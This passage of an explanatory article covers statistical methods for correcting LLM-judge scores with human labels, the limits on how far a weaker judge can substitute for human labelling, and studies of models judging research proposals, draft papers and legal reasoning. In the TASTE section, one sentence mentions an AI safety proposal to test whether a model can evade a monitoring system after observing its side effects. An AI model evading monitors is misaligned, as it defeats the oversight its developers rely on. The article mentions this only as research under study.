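| Rogan–Gladen | 1.96 | 70.1% | 4.8 points |

The evaluator passed 82% of the sample but 80% of all replies, which suggests the sampled replies were slightly better than average. The methods differ in how much they lower the human pass rate to allow for that.

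In theory, tuning the weight is essentially never worse than using the human labels alone. This is less certain with few labels, because the team must also estimate the weight, often from the same sample. *No Free Lunch* (2025) analyses this problem. Arawjo's software reduces the risk by accounting for the uncertainty in the weight.

### Reusing old labels

The Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage when the human labels come from other data, even though it looks like the worst choice in the table. Suppose the shop reuses last month's 200 labels, but this month the true pass rate drops to 50% because a storm has delayed deliveries. If the evaluator's error rates stay the same, it passes about 70% of the new replies, and Rogan–Gladen corrects this to 50%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts last month's average error of eight points and gets 62%. This is too high because the evaluator's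 average error grows when there are more bad replies that it could wrongly pass. Lee and colleagues found the same in simulations where the pass rate differed between the labelled data and the new data.

This correction depends on the evaluator's error rates staying the same, but a storm might also change the kinds of bad reply. A negative estimate of the share of good replies is one sign that the old error rates no longer apply. With a specificity of 55.8%, the evaluator should pass at least 44% of replies even if every one is bad, so a pass rate of 40% would give a negative estimate.

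Reusing error rates is riskier when a team compares models. Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers, by comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge, given as Gemma's lead in percentage points:

| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
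| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | −0.9 | +14.9 |

Gemma was better in biology, but the raw scores put it well behind Qwen, and correcting them with shared error rates more than doubled the error. The corrected estimate had a 95% confidence interval of −49 to −19, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect that Gemma was ahead. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, and a small J magnifies any mismatch in error rates. Using separate error rates widened the interval to −64 to +53, too wide to show which model was better. Prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, and its interval excluded the true value.

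Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between them, before relying on shared error rates. In biology, this would have given a clear warning. In maths, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, a difference that could be due to chance, yet the shared correction still wrongly put Qwen ahead. The check can therefore rule out sharing error rates but can't show that sharing is safe. A team with the budget should label a new sample for each model.

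### Why a weaker judge can at most double the labels

Using a weaker model to judge a stronger one can reverse their ranking. Suppose that, on a set of yes/no questions, model A gets everything right that model B does, plus ten more, and the judge is wrong on those ten. B's wrong answers then match the judge's, so using the judge's answers as the key puts B ten marks ahead of A instead of ten behind. Human labels can correct this, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

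The proof has two steps. The first shows that no unbiased method can multiply the value of the human labels by more than

1 / (1 − ρ²),

however many outputs the judge scores. This follows from the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates. Tuned prediction-powered inference is already the best possible method in this setting, so a cleverer formula won't help. For the support bot the ceiling is 200/0.66, or 303 labels. The team has already reached 300, and scoring another million replies would gain it three more.

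The second step shows that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge's agreement with the true scores is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own score. To see why, take 100 answers of which 90 are right, and a judge that makes ten mistakes:

| Where the judge makes its mistakes | Bad answers caught | Good answers failed | ρ² | Most that 200 labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on good answers | 10 of 10 | 10 | 0.44 | 360 |
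| Half on good, half on bad | 5 of 10 | 5 | 0.20 | 249 |
| All on bad answers | 0 of 10 | 0 | none | 200 |

The judge makes as many mistakes as there are bad answers. Even in the best case, half of the answers it fails are good, and in the worst case it passes every answer and adds no information. As the model approaches a perfect score, the best-case ρ² approaches 0.5, and the effective size of the human sample approaches double its actual size.

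The proof assumes that scores are either right or wrong, that people label a uniform random sample, and that the correction uses only the scores, without estimating which prompts the judge is more likely to get wrong. It also compares the judge's agreement rate with the model's success rate, which makes most sense when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply to the support bot's evaluator, because the evaluator agrees with people on 85% of replies and the bot gets only about 73% right. For such cases, Dorner and colleagues give a looser limit of 2/ε, where ε is the evaluator's error rate divided by the model's and is below 1. Here the evaluator is wrong on 15% of the sample and the bot on 26%, so the limit is about 3.5. The actual gain is 1.5.

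The evaluator helps less as the bot improves. Suppose 95% of replies become acceptable and the evaluator keeps the same sensitivity and specificity. Its agreement with people rises from 85% to 93%, because it is more accurate on good replies than on bad ones and there are now more good replies. But it misjudges 7% of replies when only 5% are unacceptable, and combining its scores with 200 human labels gives only about the same precision as 244 human labels alone.

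Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible gains on real data. On MMLU, the gain exceeded two only when the best models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it stayed below two for all six models. These models are old, but the proof depends only on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates.

There are several ways around this limit, provided the evaluator makes far fewer mistakes than the model it evaluates. A company that runs a small, cheap model in its product can use a much stronger model as the evaluator. The evaluator can also be given information that makes its task easier, such as the customer's order record and the exact policy clause, or be trained on plentiful labelled data for the task.

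Using probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts from the judge helps a little. When Dorner and colleagues made this change with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the gain rose in every case. It rose slightly above two for the weaker Llama 3 70B but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. Reusing known error rates also avoids paying for new labels, since the proof counts only labels on the model being evaluated, but it brings back the risk in Fiedler's biology test.

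### Planning the sample and reporting the result

These corrections are still uncommon. According to Arawjo, published studies often report high agreement between the judge and a few human labels, then run ordinary significance tests on the judge's scores. If the judge favours one system's style, as in the GDPval example, these tests will almost certainly show a significant difference between two equally good systems when the sample is large enough.

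A judge that agrees closely with human raters can still produce false findings. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, false findings were most common when weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for ordered ratings, was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers conventionally call almost perfect. This is probably because such a judge has little random noise, so a small consistent bias stands out. With pass/fail verdicts, a higher kappa did reduce the risk, but one simulated judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false findings about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Prediction-powered versions of the same tests kept the rate close to 5% as long as the labelled items were a random sample.

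Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, at which the human labels are as informative as about one and a half times as many labels without the judge. He suggests dropping the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. The support bot's evaluator, at 0.34, is useful but barely worth the effort. He also recommends at least 30 human labels for each system being compared, and his software does not give a corrected result with fewer than 15. To compare two versions of a bot on the same questions, people should label both versions' answers to each sampled question.

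The labels used for the correction have to be separate from any used to improve the evaluator. A team that adjusts the evaluator's prompt until it agrees with their labels for the 200 replies, and then uses the same labels to estimate the evaluator's bias, will underestimate that bias. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a simulation with 500 items, a tenth of them labelled, in which the predictor was fitted to the same labels used for the correction. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 58% of the time. Fitting on one part of the labels and correcting with another part brought this figure close to 95% once a fifth of the items were labelled.

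A team can also work backwards from the precision it wants. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows that matching the precision of n* human labels takes at least

n* · (1 − ρ²)

labels, however many outputs the evaluator scores. To match 200 labels, the support team needs at least 132, and with 10,000 scored replies it needs 133. With a ρ² of 0.7, 65 labels and 2,000 scored outputs would be enough. The team has to guess ρ² from a pilot study, and if the guess is too high it will collect too few labels.

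People need fewer labels if they put more of them where the evaluator is weak. Kim gives an example with 500 outputs of each of two kinds, where ρ² is 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other. The smallest sample that matches 200 human labels has 33 labels on the first kind and 61 on the second. But the reduction compared with sampling both kinds equally is usually small. It was 12.9% in Kim's most extreme comparison, with ρ² values of 0.8 and 0.1, and barely 2% with 0.6 and 0.3.

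Researchers have extended the method to measures other than a pass rate. In search, people judge whether each document is relevant, but teams want a score for each query, such as the share of relevant documents among the top ten results. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the correction to handle this difference between document-level judgments and query-level scores, and checks it on a public benchmark and in a live A/B test.

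Arawjo and Fiedler both publish checklists for reporting such results. Together, these cover the evaluator's exact version and prompt, how the team chose the labelled items, how well the evaluator matched people, which correction the team used, and a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the human sample. For the support bot, the main result would be that 72.7% of replies are acceptable, with a 95% confidence interval from 67.7% to 77.7%, based on 200 random human labels and 10,000 evaluator scores.

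The interval matters most when a release depends on a threshold. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for safety tests with imperfect judges. Suppose the shop requires at least 70% of replies to be acceptable. The corrected interval extends below 70%, even though the evaluator's raw score is 80%, give or take 0.8 points. The shop would therefore need more human labels, or a better bot, before it could say that the requirement was met.

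## Judging expert work on which experts disagree

The corrections in the previous section assume that the human labels are right. That is reasonable for questions about a refund policy, where a careful employee can look up the answer. But experts often disagree about which research project deserves funding or how thorough a legal argument is, so it is less clear whose judgment an evaluator should match.

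Three studies tested models on work of this kind, and their results seem to conflict. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models did little better than guessing when choosing between research proposals. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), former journal editors usually preferred a model's reviews of draft papers to those of well-paid experts. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), models' scores for legal reasoning matched people's only weakly.

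| | Research proposals | Draft papers | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work evaluated | 50 proposals by Claude Opus 4.6 | 124 drafts by academics | GPT-5.4's analyses of 22 court cases |
| What the models did | Picked the better of two | Wrote a review | Gave scores out of 5 |
| What counted as success | Matching a confident researcher's preference | Writing a better review than an expert's | Matching the average score of three law students |
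| How people did | 77% (estimated) | Editors preferred their review in 4 of 30 judgments | Hardly agreed with each other beyond chance |
| How models did | 41% to 60% | Editors preferred their review in 26 of 30 judgments | Correlation of 0.16 to 0.33 |

### Finding proposals that researchers agree on

TASTE's proposals are for four-month AI safety projects. One project would test whether a model can evade a monitoring system more easily after observing the system's side effects, such as delays. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals on a scale from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

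Before discussing the proposals, two researchers preferred the same one only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues had a model sort 129 disagreements by cause. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know of relevant earlier work. Discussion can clear up a misreading, but two well-informed people can still weigh novelty differently.

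Anthropic, where two of the three authors work, says human judgment is the only available standard for tasks this hard to verify, so the team looked for cases where people agree. After discussion, researchers who were strongly confident in their scores agreed with others 68% of the time. Averaging two partners' original scores did not produce a similar improvement, so the discussion itself seems to have helped. The final test uses only pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher scored at least two points apart, with that researcher's preference as the label.

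The human figure of 77% is an estimate. Most of the 92 pairs combine proposals written for different research questions, and often no second researcher had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore took one score for each proposal from a researcher who had not discussed it with the first researcher, then compared the two scores to see which proposal came out ahead. They dropped some pairs to limit how often each proposal appeared, and choosing different pairs would have given figures between 70% and 82%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the test partly measures agreement with that person's taste.

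Even a perfect judge would not score 100%. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently identifies it with probability a. Two researchers then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

Agreement of 77% implies that a is about 0.87, so a judge that always chose the better proposal would match 87% of the labels. Before filtering, agreement was 53% and the same judge would have matched only 62%, so the test could hardly have distinguished it from a coin toss. But the filtering limits TASTE to pairs where somebody saw a large difference, and a funding committee spends much of its time on close calls.

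### What 92 pairs can show

The standard error of a guesser's score on 92 independent pairs is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 5.2 percentage points.

All 19 models scored between 40% and 60%, as would about 95% of random guessers. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 50% to 70%. A single guesser has about a 4% chance of doing that well, but there is about a 50% chance that at least one of 19 independent guessers would. The models probably make similar choices, which lowers that chance. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence of skill.

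Small changes to the instructions could also change how the models ranked. The main test asked each model to predict a particular researcher's preference. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own judgment instead, Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46%.

These calculations understate the uncertainty, because four proposals appear in ten pairs each. On the 52 pairs without those four, Fable 5 scored 62% and people about 70%. With so few pairs, an eight-point gap could easily be due to chance. TASTE is good evidence that most of the models fall short of researchers, but weaker evidence about the best model.

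Seven of the 19 models scored below 50%. The lowest, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 41%, which could still be bad luck. A score would be clearly worse than guessing only if the model got 36 or fewer of the 92 pairs right, or 39%. A model that reliably scored that low would be useful, since a team could reverse its choices. A test would need about 200 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses.

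The test may also underestimate both the researchers and the models. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and pointed out that the models did little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

### Reviews that editors preferred

King and Worthington used 124 drafts submitted between 2019 and 2026 to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on academics' papers before they go to a journal. The drafts had 134 human reviews, which were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high.

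Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft under two conditions. In one, it had only the draft and the human reviewers' guidelines, and in the other, it had a specially written prompt and web search. To judge the reviews, GPT-5.5 first decided which topics applied to each draft, so that a paper without figures wasn't marked on its figures, and then compared the reviews overall and on seven characteristics.

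In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026), GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair of AI and human reviews. This is weak evidence of GPT-5.5's skill as a judge, because a rule that always picked the AI review would give the same verdicts. Better evidence comes from three former editors of major journals, who chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments without knowing that a model had written one of the reviews. If those judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval is 69% to 96%, so the preference is clear even in this small sample.

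Claude's reviews cited no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human reviews'. Claude's advantage remained when King and Worthington compared reviews of similar length and when they had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, so length and style don't explain the result. They separately test whether the model had an advantage on older drafts because it had learned from work published after those drafts were written.

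King and Worthington cite two other comparisons with conflicting results. Rajakumar and colleagues (2026) found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*. Zancanaro and colleagues (2026) had two editors rate reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which reviews came from AI. The editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. The studies differ in their models, manuscripts and measures, any of which could explain the conflict.

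King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers. Turner also objects that the experiment covers only the job of helping an author improve a paper, which is different from helping an editor decide what to publish. Under the rapidPeer guidelines, reviewers were not to concentrate on whether a draft suited a particular journal.

In one of King and Worthington's proposals, a journal would publish an official review prompt, and authors would submit the resulting AI review with their paper. Authors could revise until the AI review listed no more problems, which risks the over-optimisation that occurs when developers train against a reward model. The proposal also includes a second AI review with a private prompt, which would make this harder.

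### When people's scores hardly agree

Raina and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to analyse freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and predict whether the court had found a violation. A sound analysis determines, in four steps, whether the state interfered with expression and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students compared each step of GPT-5.4's analyses with the court's reasoning and scored its comprehensiveness from 1 to 5, or 0 if it was missing. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored the steps in the same way.

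The three models agreed with each other on comprehensiveness more than the students did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.09. But the models' scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.33 for GPT-5.5, 0.24 for DeepSeek and 0.16 for Claude. Raina and colleagues conclude that the model judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people. On conciseness, however, the models agreed slightly less than the students did, with an alpha of 0.08 compared with 0.11.

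Raina and colleagues attribute the students' low alpha to scores bunched at the top of the scale, and they point out that the students' scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time. This is weak reassurance, because two people who chose between 4 and 5 by tossing a coin would always be within one point of each other. The students may well have agreed that most of the analyses were good, but their scores show little agreement about which ones were better.

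This limits how closely any judge could match them. If alpha approximates the reliability r of one student's scores, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of three:

3r / (1 + 2r) = 0.27 / 1.18 ≈ 0.23.

A judge that knew the true quality perfectly could expect a correlation of at most the square root of this, about 0.48. GPT-5.5's 0.33 is about 70% of that maximum. If the students' true reliability were 0.20, which is quite possible with only 22 cases, the maximum would be 0.65 and GPT-5.5 would reach about half of it. The weak correlations could therefore come from poor judges, noisy human scores or both.

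The models' agreement with each other doesn't settle the question either, since they could share a real ability or a bias. Average scores were more informative than individual ones. GPT-5.4 worked with three prompts, and both the students and the models ranked an expert's step-by-step instructions first, a strategy derived from the court's official guide second, and plain instructions last. A team choosing between prompts would have made the same choice with either set of judges, but a student who wanted a grade for a single essay might have received quite different grades from the two.

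The replacement tests described earlier don't resolve this, because they also compare the model with what the raters have in common. Physicians' judgments of medical answers pose a milder form of the same problem.

### Why a good critic can choose badly

King and Worthington's result is compatible with TASTE's because a critique can be useful without leading to the right choice. An author can check each point in a review against the manuscript, act on the good ones and ignore the rest. This favors a reviewer that reads every page with equal care. Choosing between two projects requires deciding how much each point matters, and the choice is either right or wrong.

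Suppose proposal A has three experimental flaws that a researcher could fix in a week, while proposal B has a flawless design but repeats a published result. A model could review both accurately, listing A's flaws and praising B's design, and still choose the wrong proposal by picking the one with fewer flaws.

Similarly, the models in TASTE seem to have recognised a quality that mattered to the researchers but given it little weight. Baig and colleagues asked five models to compare each pair separately on importance, feasibility and novelty. The models' novelty ratings correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, but had little connection with the models' own overall choices. Those choices correlated at 0.56 to 0.83 with the models' importance ratings, which correlated with the researchers' preferences at only 0.07 to 0.23.

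The models also gave weight to how well the proposals answered the research question, although they had been instructed to judge the proposals on their merits instead. On the 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question, the five models were 17 points more accurate on average when Baig and colleagues hid the question.

Some of this may be correctable. Cao and colleagues' method, which learns from human labels how much each quality should count, is designed for this kind of problem. Showing the models examples of the researchers' scores and comments was less successful. It helped only some models, and the models often learned crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

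Matching an expert's score is a third task, because it also requires knowing how strictly that expert uses the scale.

### What outcomes would add

TASTE scores a model as wrong when it disagrees with the label, even if the project it chose would have turned out better. Data on how the projects turned out would make it possible to score researchers and models by the same measure. If the researchers picked the more successful project in 60% of pairs and a model did so in 65%, the model would be the better judge, even if it often disagreed with them.

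Such data is expensive. Each project has two researchers, lasts four months and comes with at least $15,000 a month for computing. Carrying out all 50 proposals would take 100 people four months and cost at least $3 million in computing alone. Funders also usually see outcomes only for the projects they chose, so they can't tell whether a rejected one would have done better.

Luck affects outcomes too. Suppose the better project in a pair succeeds 60% of the time and the worse one 40%. In 48% of pairs, both succeed or both fail. The better project succeeds in only 69% of the remaining pairs, so even a perfect judge would appear wrong in the other 31%.

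Substitutes that are easier to obtain have problems too. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) used the rate at which papers gain citations as a measure of a project's value. Models predicted this rate badly, but the team suspects that the measure is flawed. A selection committee's decision is quicker to obtain, but it is another human judgment. Baig and colleagues picked what they judged the best two of 40 AI-written proposals and submitted them to a real selection meeting without revealing their origin. The meeting ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last.

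The legal study could check GPT-5.4's predictions against the court's rulings, but this comparison was hardly informative. The predictions were right in 77% to 82% of cases, and always predicting a violation would have been right in 77%. The students' scores for comprehensiveness had almost no correlation (0.08) with whether the prediction was correct. But the court found no violation in only about five cases, too few to show that good reasoning is useless for prediction. The court also had information that GPT-5.4 lacked, such as the parties' submissions, so a sound analysis could still end in the wrong prediction.

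Outcomes are easier to measure when experiments are short and have a numerical result. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model used the result to plan the next one. Sherburn measured how much compute each model needed to match the best human expert's score on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

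This doesn't contradict TASTE, because Sherburn supplied the problems and the models didn't have to decide which were worth solving. Feedback from each experiment could also correct a bad plan, whereas TASTE's models had to judge a proposal before anyone had tried it.

For reviews, the missing experiment is fairly simple. A journal could randomly assign authors to receive an AI review or a human one, then have experts compare the revised papers without knowing which kind of review each author received. For proposals, a funder could record scores from both its researchers and an evaluator model before choosing, then fund a few randomly chosen projects on which they disagreed. The results would accumulate slowly but would include some projects that the researchers alone would have turned down.
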